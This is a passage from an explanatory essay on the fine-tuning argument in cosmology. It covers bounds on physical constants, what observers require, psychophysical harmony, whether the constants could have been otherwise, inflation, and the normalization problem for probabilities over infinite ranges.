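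The result also counts against fine-tuning, because if the chemistry of light atoms hardly depends on the constants, it does little to narrow the range of values that allow complex structure. Simulations that Burov and Tsvelik cite suggest that the fine-structure constant and the electron-to-proton mass ratio would have to increase by a factor of 10 to 100 before this chemistry changed noticeably. The tighter limits come from nuclei, stars and galaxies.

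### The limits side by side

Except where the last column mentions other changes, each row of the table assumes that the remaining parameters keep their actual values.

| Parameter | What fails below | What fails above | How firm the bound is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | Zero is harmless; at about −100 times the actual value, the universe collapses within a billion years | Beyond a few hundred times the actual value, matter disperses before many galaxies form | The mechanism is well understood, but the upper limit can rise to about 10²² times if other parameters change |
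| Higgs field's average value (246 GeV) | Below about half, hydrogen turns into neutrons | Above about five times, hydrogen is the only element | Firm for fixed mass ratios, with rough figures |
| Down quark mass (4.8 MeV) | About 1 MeV lighter, hydrogen turns into neutrons | At about three times the mass, neutrons decay inside nuclei | Firm, though the limits shift with the up quark's mass |
| Up quark mass (2.3 MeV) | Nothing known | About 1 MeV heavier, hydrogen turns into neutrons | Firm above |
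| Electron mass (0.5 MeV) | Several thousand times lighter, no stars burn | At 2.5 times the mass, hydrogen turns into neutrons | Firm above, rough below |
| Carbon resonance (379 keV above three helium nuclei) | About 300 keV lower, the usual route to carbon closes | About 300 to 500 keV higher, first oxygen and then carbon become scarce | Weak, because other routes to carbon exist and nobody knows how much life needs |
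| Early density ripples (2 in 100,000) | Below about 1 in a million, gas does not form stars | Above about 1 in 100, black holes swallow much of the matter | Good to about a factor of ten, and dependent on dark energy and the amount of matter |

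## What counts as an observer

Physicists can calculate under what conditions stars stop burning or atoms fall apart, but their equations contain no term for observers, so any conclusion about observers also requires a claim about what observers need. Writers on fine-tuning variously discuss the conditions for carbon-based life, life of any kind, complex structure, or conscious observers, and they often switch between these without saying so.

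Carbon-based life is one kind of life, and life of any kind presumably needs complex structure, though complex structure can exist without life. The region of parameter space that permits carbon-based life therefore lies inside the region that permits life, which lies inside the region that permits complex structure. Conscious observers fit less neatly into this ordering. The androids that Adams allows for would be observers without being alive, and if very simple matter could be conscious, a universe could have observers without complex structure.

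How much the strong nuclear force could vary depends on what observers are assumed to need. In Oberhummer's models, stars make both carbon and oxygen only if the force changes by no more than 0.5 per cent. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, quotes much looser figures from Robin Collins for the stability of nuclei. Halving the force would make the elements essential to carbon-based life unstable, and a slightly larger reduction would leave only hydrogen.

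| Target | What the universe must contain | How far the strong force could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-based life | Plenty of carbon and oxygen | 0.5 per cent in Oberhummer's models, more in newer ones, and less than 50 per cent in any case |
| Life of any kind | Lasting structures that can use energy and reproduce | Unknown, but no further than for complex structure |
| Complex structure | Parts that can combine in many stable ways | Slightly more than 50 per cent |
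| Conscious observers | Whatever physical states go with experience | As for complex structure if minds need it; without limit if they do not |

Nobody has a general theory of life, so physicists cannot calculate which region of parameter space permits life of any kind, but they can put an upper limit on its size. If life needs complex structure, and only a tiny region permits complex structure, then the region that permits life is also tiny, whatever form life takes. Showing that only a tiny region permits carbon-based life would not support this conclusion, because other kinds of life might be possible outside that region.

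### Unknown forms of life

Some critics of fine-tuning object that "we simply do not know" what forms intelligent life may take, as one quoted by Fumagalli puts it. Life on Earth evolved to use what was available here, so its requirements are a poor guide to what might have worked elsewhere. Fumagalli accepts that other forms of life may be possible. Barnes points out that fine-tuning was never the claim that all life must be carbon-based.

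Defenders reply that most of the altered universes would lack any material from which observers could form, not just carbon. Lewis and colleagues distinguish universes by whether their contents can stick together. For example, they estimate that if dark energy had the density physicists expect from quantum theory, an observable universe might contain a single electron, so life could be ruled out there without first defining it.

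Fumagalli makes the same point with a figure from Stephen Hawking. If, one second after the Big Bang, the universe had been expanding more slowly by one part in 10¹⁷, it would have collapsed before reaching its present size. This example is weaker because many cosmologists explain the precise rate by inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the first fraction of a second, rather than treating it as a free parameter.

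Nobody has examined every possible universe. Barnes argues that if life-permitting universes are rare among those physicists have explored, we can reasonably expect them to be rare just beyond that range too. This inference assumes that physicists have recognised the life-permitting universes, and the example of a universe without a weak force suggests that they sometimes miss one.

A universe of hydrogen alone favors the defenders. Lewis and colleagues joke that the only shape its contents can take is a "pile". Collins, quoted in Cavedon-Taylor's *Are the Psychophysical Laws Fine-Tuned?*, says that hydrogen gas could not make up an intelligent being because "there is simply not enough stable complexity". The philosopher Bradley Monton has considered whether colliding hydrogen atoms might still give rise to a mind, since minds may not depend on any particular material. But a mind has to store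 information, and in a gas each collision scrambles the pattern that earlier ones left. Frozen hydrogen could hold a pattern for longer, so this doesn't prove that a hydrogen mind is impossible, but nobody has described how such a pattern could process information or reproduce.

Suppose a universe has dozens of stable elements and a rich chemistry, but almost no carbon. The defenders' reply does not apply, because this universe has plenty of elements to build with. It is safer to count it as permitting observers. The carbon resonance then no longer counts as a case of fine-tuning, since it affects only the supply of carbon and oxygen. The outer limits on the Higgs value, dark energy and the early ripples stay roughly the same, because a universe beyond them has hardly any chemistry or hardly any galaxies.

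If allowing for unfamiliar life widened one of these windows, the effect would depend on whether the window is measured on a linear or logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, a Higgs window ten times as wide would still cover less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the values up to the Planck scale. On a logarithmic scale, raising the window's upper limit tenfold would roughly double its width.

### Minds in a universe of hydrogen

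A physicist who knew the state of every particle in a brain could in principle predict what the brain would do. To conclude that it has experiences, the physicist would also need a premise about which physical states are conscious. People readily assume that brains are conscious and clouds of hydrogen are not. Applying physics to observers in other universes requires assuming the same is true there.

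Dualists, who believe that experiences are distinct from physical states, have reason to question this. On their view, psychophysical laws determine which experiences go with which physical states, and these laws might have been different. Sinhababu uses this possibility against the fine-tuning argument for God. A good God would presumably want minds capable of love, knowledge and friendship, and would not care whether the beings that had them were carbon-based and "somewhat squishy". Under other psychophysical laws, protons and electrons could have such minds, even in a universe of hydrogen.

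Sinhababu describes laws that might give minds to particles. Under these laws, protons and electrons yearn for each other as their opposite charges draw them together, and fall in love when they form an atom. Two electrons a prime number of centimetres apart experience a heartfelt talk about their pasts. Six particles that form a regular hexagon share a sense of awe. Sinhababu points out that the fundamental laws of physics also deal with particles, so although these laws sound absurd, laws that give minds only to things as complicated as brains are the unusual ones. If panpsychism is true, meaning that consciousness is everywhere in nature, electrons may already have minds, and even our universe did not need fine-tuned constants to contain minds.

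A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible constants permits observers under psychophysical laws like ours, and that all of them do under the friendliest laws. Someone who treats these shares as probabilities, and gives the friendly laws a chance of only one per cent, should put the probability of observers on the chance hypothesis at

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ 0.01.

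The existence of observers is then no more surprising than a one-in-a-hundred event. To avoid this result, a defender of the argument must show that friendly laws are impossible or extremely improbable, or give a reason to leave them out.

### Are electron minds possible, and would they be observers?

Many philosophers think that mental states are physical states of a complicated kind, which would make a loving electron impossible. Sinhababu answers that theists cannot say this, because they believe in a God who loves without having a body. Cavedon-Taylor replies that an infinite mind might need no physical basis even if finite minds need one of the right sort. The logic is sound, but it does not show that electrons could not have minds, and Cavedon-Taylor does not claim that it does. People who argue from fine-tuning to many universes have an easier answer. As Sinhababu notes, they need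 not believe in any non-physical mind, so they can deny that friendlier laws are possible.

In Leslie's parable, an onlooker who sees a bullet hit an isolated fly can ignore flies on distant parts of the wall. This suggests that we can likewise leave out the friendly laws, hold the psychophysical laws fixed, and ask only why the constants suit them. Sinhababu objects that marksmen like to hit isolated targets, but God has no obvious reason to want minds under laws that make them hard to produce.

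One of Cavedon-Taylor's reasons is that many electrons in such a universe would be lonely, because each hydrogen atom has only one electron, and they would have our capacity for love but few companions. Another is that, under laws slightly more favorable to consciousness than ours, networks of water pipes might be conscious but unable to move or communicate, like patients with locked-in syndrome. The worry about pipes is reasonable, but the one about electrons is less convincing, because laws that let particles converse at prime-numbered distances could also give them companions.

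A different reply is that such minds would not be agents. An electron goes where physical forces take it, whatever it feels, while Collins describes beings that can make morally significant choices. Sinhababu answers that physical states of the brain produce human actions too. If a brain state can be a desire and also move an arm, then an electron's charge could be a desire and also move the electron. People who think free will is compatible with physical causes can grant it to electrons, while those who disagree have just as much trouble explaining how brains have it.

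It is harder to see how an electron could reason or observe. To register a fact, a thing has to change because of that fact and keep the change. Brains do this, but an electron has almost no internal states to change, and all electrons have the same mass and charge. Sinhababu suggests that the laws of nature could instead tie an electron's memories to its past and its surroundings. Such memories would not affect what the electron did next, so it could not adjust its behaviour to evidence, though it might have the experience of seeming to remember and reason. Observers do not need complex structure if such experiences are enough, but they do if they have to register facts physically.

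Psychophysical laws favorable to minds would also need explaining. Sinhababu concedes that psychophysical laws have to fit the physical ones. If they gave minds only to charged particles, for example, a universe without charge would have no minds. If most pairings of physical and psychophysical laws produce no minds, the existence of any minds is a new case of fine-tuning. Sinhababu thinks this may be the most promising direction for the argument, but adds that the psychophysical laws could be broad enough to fit almost any physics, perhaps giving minds to anything that moves. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid examines why psychophysical laws match the states of the universe in a way that produces any experience. Schmid borrows possible answers from two related problems and finds that several face new difficulties.

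### Psychophysical harmony

The electrons in the story are also lucky to feel delight when they come together. The laws could have made them feel delight when they were torn apart instead, without changing how they moved. Cutter and Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that human experiences, too, fit human behaviour and bodily states remarkably well, and that this is strong evidence for God.

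When you touch a hot stove, your brain enters a state that makes you pull your hand away and avoid stoves in future. If dualism is true, psychophysical laws pair this state with pain, which is bad and gives you a reason to do both. The laws could have paired it with pleasure instead. If physical causes are also enough to explain everything the body does, you would then recoil from things you enjoyed, and an outside observer would notice nothing odd.

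In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) calls this match "normative harmony" and imagines several ways it could fail. In one, the laws give everybody the same lukewarm sensation all the time, as if lying in a tepid pool. In another, oranges taste like rotten flesh, but people still eat them eagerly and praise the taste.

Natural selection explains why animals have brain states that make them avoid injury, but not why those states hurt, if the animals would have behaved the same way whatever they felt. Cutter and Crummett accept the usual evolutionary account of why injuries cause pain, but argue that it assumes that pain goes with avoidance.

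People's reports of their experiences also tend to be true. Someone who says that a reddish experience is more like an orangeish one than a greenish one is right, although by assumption the brain would have produced the same words with a different experience or with none at all. Cutter and Crummett compare this to a machine that prints "LOUD" just after a loud noise and "RISING" just after a rising tone. A common cause inside the machine would explain why certain words go with certain sounds, but not why the words describe the sounds correctly.

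They conclude that harmony is very improbable if nothing directs the universe towards anything of value. Most conceivable psychophysical laws would be disharmonious, and so would the simplest ones, such as a law that pairs every physical state with the same buzzing noise. God would have reason to choose laws that allow rational agents. In an example with made-up numbers, harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists, which they call a very conservative estimate. Prior odds of 1 to 10 that God exists then become 5 to 1 in favour. They add that harmony may support other views equally well, such as the view that the universe tends towards value without a God.

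Observers do not need this much harmony. People whose pleasures and pains were swapped could still observe the universe. Cutter and Crummett therefore argue that even if the existence of many universes with varying laws would make our life-permitting constants unsurprising, it would still be surprising to find ourselves in such a harmonious universe.

### Objections to the argument from harmony

The claim that most conceivable psychophysical laws are disharmonious depends on a way of counting them. In physics, the equations at least identify which constants could vary. Nobody has written down a psychophysical equation with parameters to vary, so the claim that harmony is improbable rests largely on how easily people can imagine alternatives.

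Another objection is that pain may be bad only because we dislike and avoid it. Any experience that played the same role would then be equally bad, and there would be no coincidence to explain. Cutter and Crummett ask us to imagine a disembodied mind that has exactly the experience of a torture victim. It cannot flinch or flee, but its experience still seems bad. They add that this objection doesn't explain why people's reports about their experiences are accurate.

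Dualists can also hold that pain itself causes avoidance, so that natural selection could act on it. Cutter and Crummett reply that the laws might have made pleasure cause avoidance instead. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that this is inconceivable, because pain, if it has any effects, must dispose a person to try to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett largely accept this for mental effects such as trying, but not for bodily movements, because reflection alone doesn't rule out laws under which pain would put out a candle on the other side of the world.

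Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, agrees that harmony calls for explanation but proposes a response that does not involve God. If rocks and stars also have experiences, and most of these are not harmonious, then the harmony in living things is like one winning ticket in a lottery with many players. Different laws might apply to different kinds of thing, and at least one kind would probably turn out harmonious. The drawback is that this requires an enormous amount of disorderly experience that nobody can detect. Saad also considers laws that make experiences cause whatever they give a reason for, but finds that one can still ask why these laws hold when so many others would not have produced harmony.

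### If experiences are physical states

Physicalists believe that consciousness is entirely physical. On the simplest version, the identity theory, pain is a certain state of the brain, as water is H₂O, and no separate law connects the two. An electron cannot be in love, because it has no parts to arrange in the required way. On this view, observers need complex structure, so the limits that physicists calculate for such structure apply to them.

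Which structures count still depends on the theory. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so they can accept minds made of silicon or of something unfamiliar. If pain is instead a particular carbon-based state, only carbon-based beings can feel it, and the region for conscious observers shrinks to the region for carbon-based life. But Pautz argues that people who hold this view should consider the difference trivial, because silicon creatures would have states just as valuable and informative as ours. They would then have little reason to care whether the universe was tuned for our states in particular.

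The identity theory may also dissolve the puzzle of harmony. According to Pautz, the puzzle requires a brain state that causes behaviour and a distinct experience that gives reasons for it. Identity theorists hold that the two are the same thing, and can say that an experience is bad because we tend to avoid it. Pautz rejects the theory, partly because it seems obvious that some experiences are bad in themselves, but admits to having no good solution to the puzzle. Other physicalists hold that experiences are distinct from brain states but follow from them necessarily. They still have to explain why these connections are all harmonious.

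Cutter and Crummett think that even the identity theory leaves harmony surprising. Before looking at the evidence, a functionalist knows only that pain is some functional state. It could be a state that makes people avoid things or one that makes them seek things out, and functionalism alone does not favour the first, harmonious answer. They compare this to finding a neat ring of boulders on an island. Even if you had thought that people could not move boulders, you would now conclude that someone had been there and was able to move them. In the same way, they argue, harmony should make a functionalist suspect that God exists and chose which experiences go with which physical states.

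This reply assumes that painful states that everyone seeks out are conceivable. Some physicalists deny this. For them, "pain" partly means a state that makes creatures avoid its causes, so pain that everyone pursued would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Cutter and Crummett set this view aside, but even a modest chance that it is right weakens their argument considerably. If the view is right, harmony is practically guaranteed. So someone who gives the view a probability of one in five if God does not exist must give harmony a probability of at least about 0.2 without God. Its probability with God cannot be more than 1. Harmony is then at most about five times as likely with God as without, not 50 times, and prior odds of 1 to 10 rise to no more than about 1 to 2.

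## Whether the laws and constants could have been different

Calculations about universes with other constants matter only if those universes are possible in some sense. In *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*, Lewis and Barnes (2021) quote a colleague who doubts that such universes are possible: "There is no fine-tuning if there are no knobs."

### Four senses of "possible"

A universe is physically possible if it is consistent with our laws. If the constants are part of those laws, a universe with a heavier electron is physically impossible by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that our constants then have a physical probability of one and all others have zero. The fine-tuning argument fails trivially if it relies on physical probability in this sense, but the same reasoning would dismiss any question about why the laws are as they are. Barnes notes that the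 laws determine what can happen in a universe that obeys them, not which laws there could have been. Other values would be physically possible if a random process in the early universe set the constants, because the deeper laws governing that process would allow them.

A universe with different constants is mathematically possible if the equations still describe a consistent world with those values in them. Barnes considers it settled that such universes are possible, because theorists easily describe ones that contain no contradiction. However, the theories of particle physics have proved extremely difficult to construct with full mathematical rigour, and *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) offers a hunch that a rigorous construction may be possible only for certain values of the constants. If so, the other universes that physicists describe would contain hidden contradictions.

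A universe is metaphysically possible if things, given what they are, really could have been that way. The philosopher Saul Kripke used the example of gold, which has atomic number 79. A yellow metal with a different atomic number would not be gold, so gold necessarily has atomic number 79, even though people needed experiments as well as logic to discover this.

Finally, a universe is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. Physicists have measured the electron's mass, so a heavier electron is possible in this sense only if we set that measurement aside and ask what we would expect from the rest of our knowledge.

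Fumagalli's version of the fine-tuning argument uses degrees of belief, so it requires only that other values of the constants be epistemically possible. Asking instead for the best explanation of why the constants have these values rather than others assumes that other values were metaphysically possible.

### A theory without free numbers

According to the necessity objection, the constants had to have the values they do, so there are no alternatives to contrast them with and nothing to explain. One version comes from physics. Albert Einstein hoped for laws so tightly determined that nobody could change a constant "without destroying the theory". Fumagalli notes that Einstein presented this as faith in the intelligibility of nature, not as something he had shown. In 1968 the physicist Geoffrey Chew described nature as "the only possible nature consistent with itself".

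Physicists have already derived many numbers that were once free parameters, which is the main reason to hope they will derive the rest. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) gives this reason but concludes that they probably won't derive them all. Hincks calls the hope wishful thinking, because modern science advanced by measuring things that nobody could deduce. Lewis and Barnes joke about how strangely specific a philosophical principle would have to be to fix the electron's mass at 4.185463 × 10⁻²³ in Planck units.

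Einstein's hope is also weaker than Chew's claim, because a theory might have no adjustable numbers and still be only one of many such theories. Counterbalance's *Fine Tuning and the Laws of Nature* suggests that we could then still speak of fine-tuning by comparing our laws with slightly different systems of laws. The objection rules out every such comparison only if just one system of laws is possible.

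String theory, which many physicists consider the most promising candidate for a unified theory of all the forces, once seemed likely to fulfil Einstein's hope of removing adjustable dimensionless numbers from physics, because its basic equations contain none. But the theory requires extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to notice, and they can curl up in an enormous number of ways. Each stable arrangement is a low-energy solution, or vacuum, with its own particle masses and force strengths. A common estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions. The freedom Einstein wanted to remove therefore reappears in the choice of solution, even if only one describes an actual universe. Some physicists suspect that many apparently workable laws are incompatible with quantum gravity. This would reduce the number of possibilities, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

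### Laws that hold of necessity

The other version of the objection comes from philosophy. *Fine-Tuned of Necessity?* (2018) bases it on the view that a property is defined by what it does. Negatively charged particles repel one another, so on this view a property that made particles attract one another in some other universe would not be negative charge. The paper argues that the same applies to the strength of a force. If gravity followed a different constant, the property responsible would be something similar to mass, which the paper calls "schmass", so the gravitational constant has to be the same wherever there is mass.

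Many philosophers reject this view of properties. Followers of David Hume think that laws only summarise what happens, so anything could have happened instead. Others, including David Armstrong, think that laws connect properties but could have connected them differently.

Even if the view is right, the universe might have contained schmass instead of mass, so one can still ask why it contains properties that permit observers. Defenders of the objection must therefore also claim that the same basic properties exist in every possible world, a position that the philosopher Alexander Bird calls strong necessitarianism. *Fine-Tuned of Necessity?* argues that this position would be simple and would give a final answer to the question of why these properties exist. But anyone who accepts brute facts can deny that the question has an answer. The proposal also covers only laws and constants, so initial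 conditions, such as the ripples in the early universe, would need a further argument.

Those who think the laws and constants are necessary deny that being able to imagine a heavier electron shows that one was possible. They reply that people can also imagine water that is not H₂O, because imagination depends on what a person knows. The philosopher John Heil adds that the world would look exactly the same if every truth about it were necessary. This weakens the argument from imagination, but it also means that appearances don't support necessity. In *Laws of Nature*, Kimpton-Nye tries to reconcile the two sides with an account in which the laws are metaphysically necessary but, in another sense, could have been different.

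### Uncertainty about what is necessary

A digit of pi that nobody has computed could not have been any other digit, yet it is reasonable to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one in ten. *Fine-Tuned of Necessity?* makes the same point with Lois Lane, who can reasonably doubt that Clark Kent is Superman even though they are necessarily the same person. The paper concludes that the necessity objection may work against an argument about the best explanation but fails against one that uses degrees of belief.

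Let *N* be the hypothesis that the constants are necessary, and *O* the fact that they permit observers. Then

Pr(*O*) = Pr(*N*) × Pr(*O* | *N*) + Pr(not *N*) × Pr(*O* | not *N*).

The paper allows that Pr(*O* | *N*) may be as high as 1, but takes Pr(*N*) to be extremely low, using one in a million as an illustration. But a philosopher who finds the case for necessity attractive might give *N* a probability of one in ten. Pr(*O*) would then be at least 0.1, and life-permitting constants would not be very surprising.

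A better reply is that Pr(*O* | *N*) should not be close to 1, because *N* rules out the constants being different without specifying their values. Learning that an unknown digit of pi is necessary does not make it more likely to be a 7. Suppose that one in a million of the possible values permits observers, and that we treat this share as a probability. If we have no other information about which values are necessary, Pr(*O* | *N*) is also one in a million, and so is Pr(*O*), however probable *N* is. Adding the actual values to *N* would make observers certain, but the new hypothesis would be one of a vast number of the form "the constants must be these", and its prior probability would be correspondingly small.

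### Whether necessary laws would still be notable

This reply would no longer apply if a theory derived every constant from principles that had no alternative. Carr and Rees wrote in 1979 that it "would still be remarkable" if the relationships dictated by the theory were the ones that life needs. Barnes quotes the physicist Frank Wilczek, who writes that such a lucky coincidence "really strains credulity". *The Beginning and the End* holds instead that such a theory would solve the problem of fine-tuning and leave only the metaphysical question of why there is something rather than nothing.

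The disagreement is partly about whether a necessary fact can call for explanation. Baras argues in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?* that some do, and borrows an example from Marc Lange. On a calculator's 1 to 9 keys, you can make a six-digit number by typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal, starting from either end, and then typing them in reverse. The bottom row, for example, gives 123321. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37.

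This could not have been otherwise, but it has an explanation. The digits on each line are evenly spaced, so they can be written as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. The six-digit number is then

111,111*a* + 12,210*d*,

and 37 divides both 111,111 and 12,210. By contrast, hardly anyone would look for a special reason why 5 × 8,965 = 44,825.

So necessity does not rule out explanation. But Baras distinguishes facts that make us curious or lead us to expect an explanation from facts that give us reason to abandon a belief. If a coin alternates between heads and tails for hundreds of tosses, we should stop believing it is an ordinary coin tossed fairly. The calculator numbers do not seem to challenge any belief in this way. Baras leaves open the possibility that they give us some reason to revise our beliefs, but that our confidence in mathematical proof outweighs it.

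The fine-tuning argument asks us to reject chance, so it needs a fact that gives us reason to abandon a belief. If the only possible laws permitted observers, it would be sensible to look for a general feature of those laws that leads to stars and chemistry, much as even spacing explains the calculator numbers, but there might not be one. The six nines in a row that begin at the 762nd decimal place of pi are, as far as anyone knows, a coincidence. The case for the usual alternatives to chance would also be weaker, because other universes could not have different constants and a designer would have had none to choose. *Fine-Tuned of Necessity?* suggests that necessary laws that permit life would still be somewhat more likely if God exists, but considers this a much weaker argument.

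### How inflation explains the early density

Physics can also explain a value without showing that it is necessary. The best example is the density of the early universe, which had to be extremely close to a critical value. Hincks writes that if the universe had been one per cent denser one second after the Big Bang, it would have collapsed in less than seven minutes. If it had been slightly less dense, matter would have spread out too quickly to form stars. Physicists call this the flatness problem because at exactly the critical density, space is flat, meaning it obeys the geometry taught in school.

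The universe had to start so close to the critical density because ordinary expansion magnifies any difference. In Barnes's equations, the gap between the actual and critical densities, as a share of the actual density, is proportional to

1 / (ρ*R*²),

where ρ is the density and *R* measures the size of the universe. As space expands, the density of matter falls as 1/*R*³ and that of radiation as 1/*R*⁴. The product ρ*R*² therefore shrinks and the gap widens. It has widened by a factor of about 10¹⁶ since the universe was one second old. For the density to be anywhere near critical today, it had to match the critical value at that time to about one part in 10¹⁶.

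Inflation, the proposed burst of rapid expansion, has the opposite effect. While it lasts, ρ stays almost constant as *R* grows, so the gap shrinks as 1/*R*². Hincks compares the growth to a proton reaching the size of the Solar System within about 10⁻³⁴ seconds. This roughly 10²⁸-fold increase in size would shrink the gap by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. Ordinary expansion has since widened the gap by a factor of only about 10⁵⁰, so the density would still be very close to critical today even if it had started far from the critical value.

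Inflation also explains why the early universe was so uniform. The oldest light astronomers can detect comes from roughly 10,000 regions that would never have been in contact without inflation, yet their densities were almost the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the strongest evidence for inflation is that it seems to have correctly predicted the pattern of ripples in this light. Some eminent cosmologists, including Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok, remain highly critical of the theory.

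### Why few constants resemble the early density

The critical density is a special value whether or not anyone exists to observe it, so a physical process unrelated to observers can drive the universe towards it. The universe's total electric charge is similar. Barnes calculates that if the numbers of protons and electrons in a star or planet differed by one part in 10³⁷, electrical repulsion would overcome gravity and the body would fall apart. But Barnes does not consider this a good case of fine-tuning, partly because zero charge is a special value that some unknown process might naturally produce.

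Nothing similar is known to single out a particular value for the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most of the constants form no clear pattern, which makes it hard to imagine a mechanism that would produce them.

The Solar System provides an older example of this difference. In 1734 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli noted that the orbits of the six known planets lay within about seven degrees of one another, and estimated the odds of this happening by chance at about one in 371,000. Astronomers now explain the alignment by the formation of planets from a rotating disc of gas and dust. But the number of planets and their masses depended on accidents of how the system formed. The lack of a pattern in the constants is still only weak evidence that no mechanism exists, because physicists may have overlooked one. Alan Guth, for example, did not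 publish the idea of inflation until 1981.

### Whether a deeper law removes the puzzle

Barnes doubts that progress in physics will necessarily solve the fine-tuning problem. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists a push happens to equal the mass that gravity pulls on. A deeper theory can explain such a coincidence by connecting the two quantities, as Einstein's theory of gravity did. But fine-tuning is a match between physical quantities and what observers need, so a theory might explain why a constant has its value without explaining why that value suits observers.

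A deeper theory can still make the puzzle smaller if a large enough share of its own possibilities permits observers. If inflation produces a nearly critical density from most starting conditions, a requirement of one part in 10¹⁶ almost disappears. But inflation needs a field that keeps it going long enough and leaves ripples of a suitable size. If only a tiny share of possible fields would do this, the field needs explaining instead of the density. Similarly, a theory that derived thirty constants from a single number would do little to reduce the puzzle if only one in 10³⁰ values of that number permitted observers.

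A theory with no free numbers has no such share to calculate. Counterbalance suggests comparing the theory with neighbouring systems of laws, but physicists have no agreed way to vary an equation itself, though they know how to vary the numbers in it.

Physicists who expect a future theory to fix the constants can accept the argument's conclusion, which is only that the constants did not get their values by chance. But life-permitting values are no more probable if some unknown law fixes the constants than if chance sets them. A specific theory could make those values more probable if its principles were plausible on other grounds and led to them.

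## In what sense a life-permitting universe is improbable

A range of values can occupy a small share of parameter space without having a small probability, just as a good darts player can hit the bullseye often even though it covers very little of the board. To show that life-permitting constants are improbable on the chance hypothesis, defenders of the fine-tuning argument have to say what kind of probability they mean and how to spread it over the values the constants might have had.

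### Physical, logical and epistemic probability

Physical probability, or chance, is a property of processes in the world, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Life-permitting constants can be improbable in this sense only if a random process set them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual case for fine-tuning does not depend on any such process.

The philosopher Hans Halvorson has argued that the laws do settle the chances, and that this defeats the argument. An urn holds one yellow ball and 99 purple ones, so the chance of drawing yellow is one in a hundred, and no story about who filled the urn can change that. Likewise, if the laws make a life-permitting universe improbable, no hypothesis about a designer can make it probable. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, replies that the contents of an urn do not fix any chances,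 because these depend on how someone draws the ball. Suppose the urn is transparent, and we think it equally likely that the person drawing ignores colour or picks by colour. If we also have no idea which colour a picky person would prefer, the probability of yellow is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.25.

This figure is not the chance of any known process. It is the confidence that our information makes reasonable.

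Logical probability measures how strongly one statement supports another as a matter of logic alone. Logic does not rule out any real number as the value of a constant, so the range of possible values is infinite. Critics add that logic gives no reason to favour some of these values over others, which suggests spreading the probability evenly across them.

Most recent defenders use epistemic probability, the degree of confidence that a body of information makes reasonable. It lets them use what physicists know about a constant without assuming that a chance process set its value. Barnes points out that nobody could test theories with chances alone, because a theory is not the outcome of a chance process. The information must leave out the measured values of the constants and, more awkwardly, the fact that we exist. Barnes's version is close to logical probability, since it treats probability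 as a relation between statements that holds whatever anyone believes. But the information includes a physical theory, which may favour some values over others.

### The normalization problem

The simplest assumption is that a constant is equally likely to take any value from 0 to *R*. If observers can exist only if it falls in a window of width *w* within that range, the probability of a life-permitting value is *w*/*R*. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, imagines a constant *K* that must lie between 8.0 and 20.2. If *K* could take any value from 0 to a million, the probability is 12.2/1,000,000, or about one in 82,000.

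If *K* has no upper limit, the calculation breaks down. As *R* grows, *w*/*R* shrinks towards zero, and no even spread over the whole infinite range exists for it to settle into. To see why, cut the range into intervals one unit wide: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on. An even spread gives each the same probability, *p*. Standard probability theory includes a rule called countable additivity, which says that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up even when there is an endless list of them. The total is therefore

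*p* + *p* + *p* + …

The total probability must equal one, since *K* must have some value. But if *p* is zero, the total is zero, and if *p* is more than zero, the total is infinite.

This is the normalization problem, named after the requirement that probabilities add up to one. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup made it a central objection to fine-tuning arguments in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2001), and Colyvan, Garfield and Priest developed it further in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (2005). They accept the physics of fine-tuning but deny that it shows our universe to be improbable. They argue that any standard way of measuring gives a life-permitting value a probability of zero, which would suggest that such a value is impossible.

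They also object that a probability of zero blocks the next step of the argument, because Bayes's rule divides by the probability of the evidence. This objection holds only if every hypothesis gives the evidence zero probability. If a rival to chance gives it a probability of 0.1, the rule works, but anyone who gave the rival even a tiny prior probability would become certain that chance is false.

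### Coarse tuning

Suppose one constant has a window one unit wide and another has one a billion units wide. For any finite *R*, the second window is a billion times as probable as the first. As *R* grows without limit, both probabilities fall to zero, so the wide window looks as improbable as the narrow one. McGrew and colleagues consider this absurd. Nobody would be impressed to learn that life requires *K* to lie between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000, but an argument based on that range would be as strong as one based on the range from 8.0 to 20.2.

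Pruss accepts this consequence and defends the argument from coarse tuning. Suppose you learn that a bomb will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no bias towards any place. No standard probability distribution can represent your view, but you still have no reason to fear for the Earth, and you should be willing to bet heavily that the blast will not be near it. If you learned that the blast would be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles, you could calculate that the bet was good, and if you learned that it would be farther away, you would be certain to win. Since you should bet in either case, you should bet before you learn which is true. Pruss argues that the same reasoning applies to *K*. Widening the range of possible values can only make a particular window less likely, so removing the limit cannot make a life-permitting value more likely.

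Pruss makes room for such judgements by giving up countable additivity and requiring only that probabilities add up for finite lists. Standard theory already makes a similar exception. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each exact value has probability zero, yet together the values have probability one. Mathematicians accept this because there are uncountably many values, too many to put in a list. Pruss replies that our reasons for expecting probabilities to add up never depended on whether an infinity was countable. The philosopher Jeffrey Koperski also thinks defenders of fine-tuning can accept coarse tuning.

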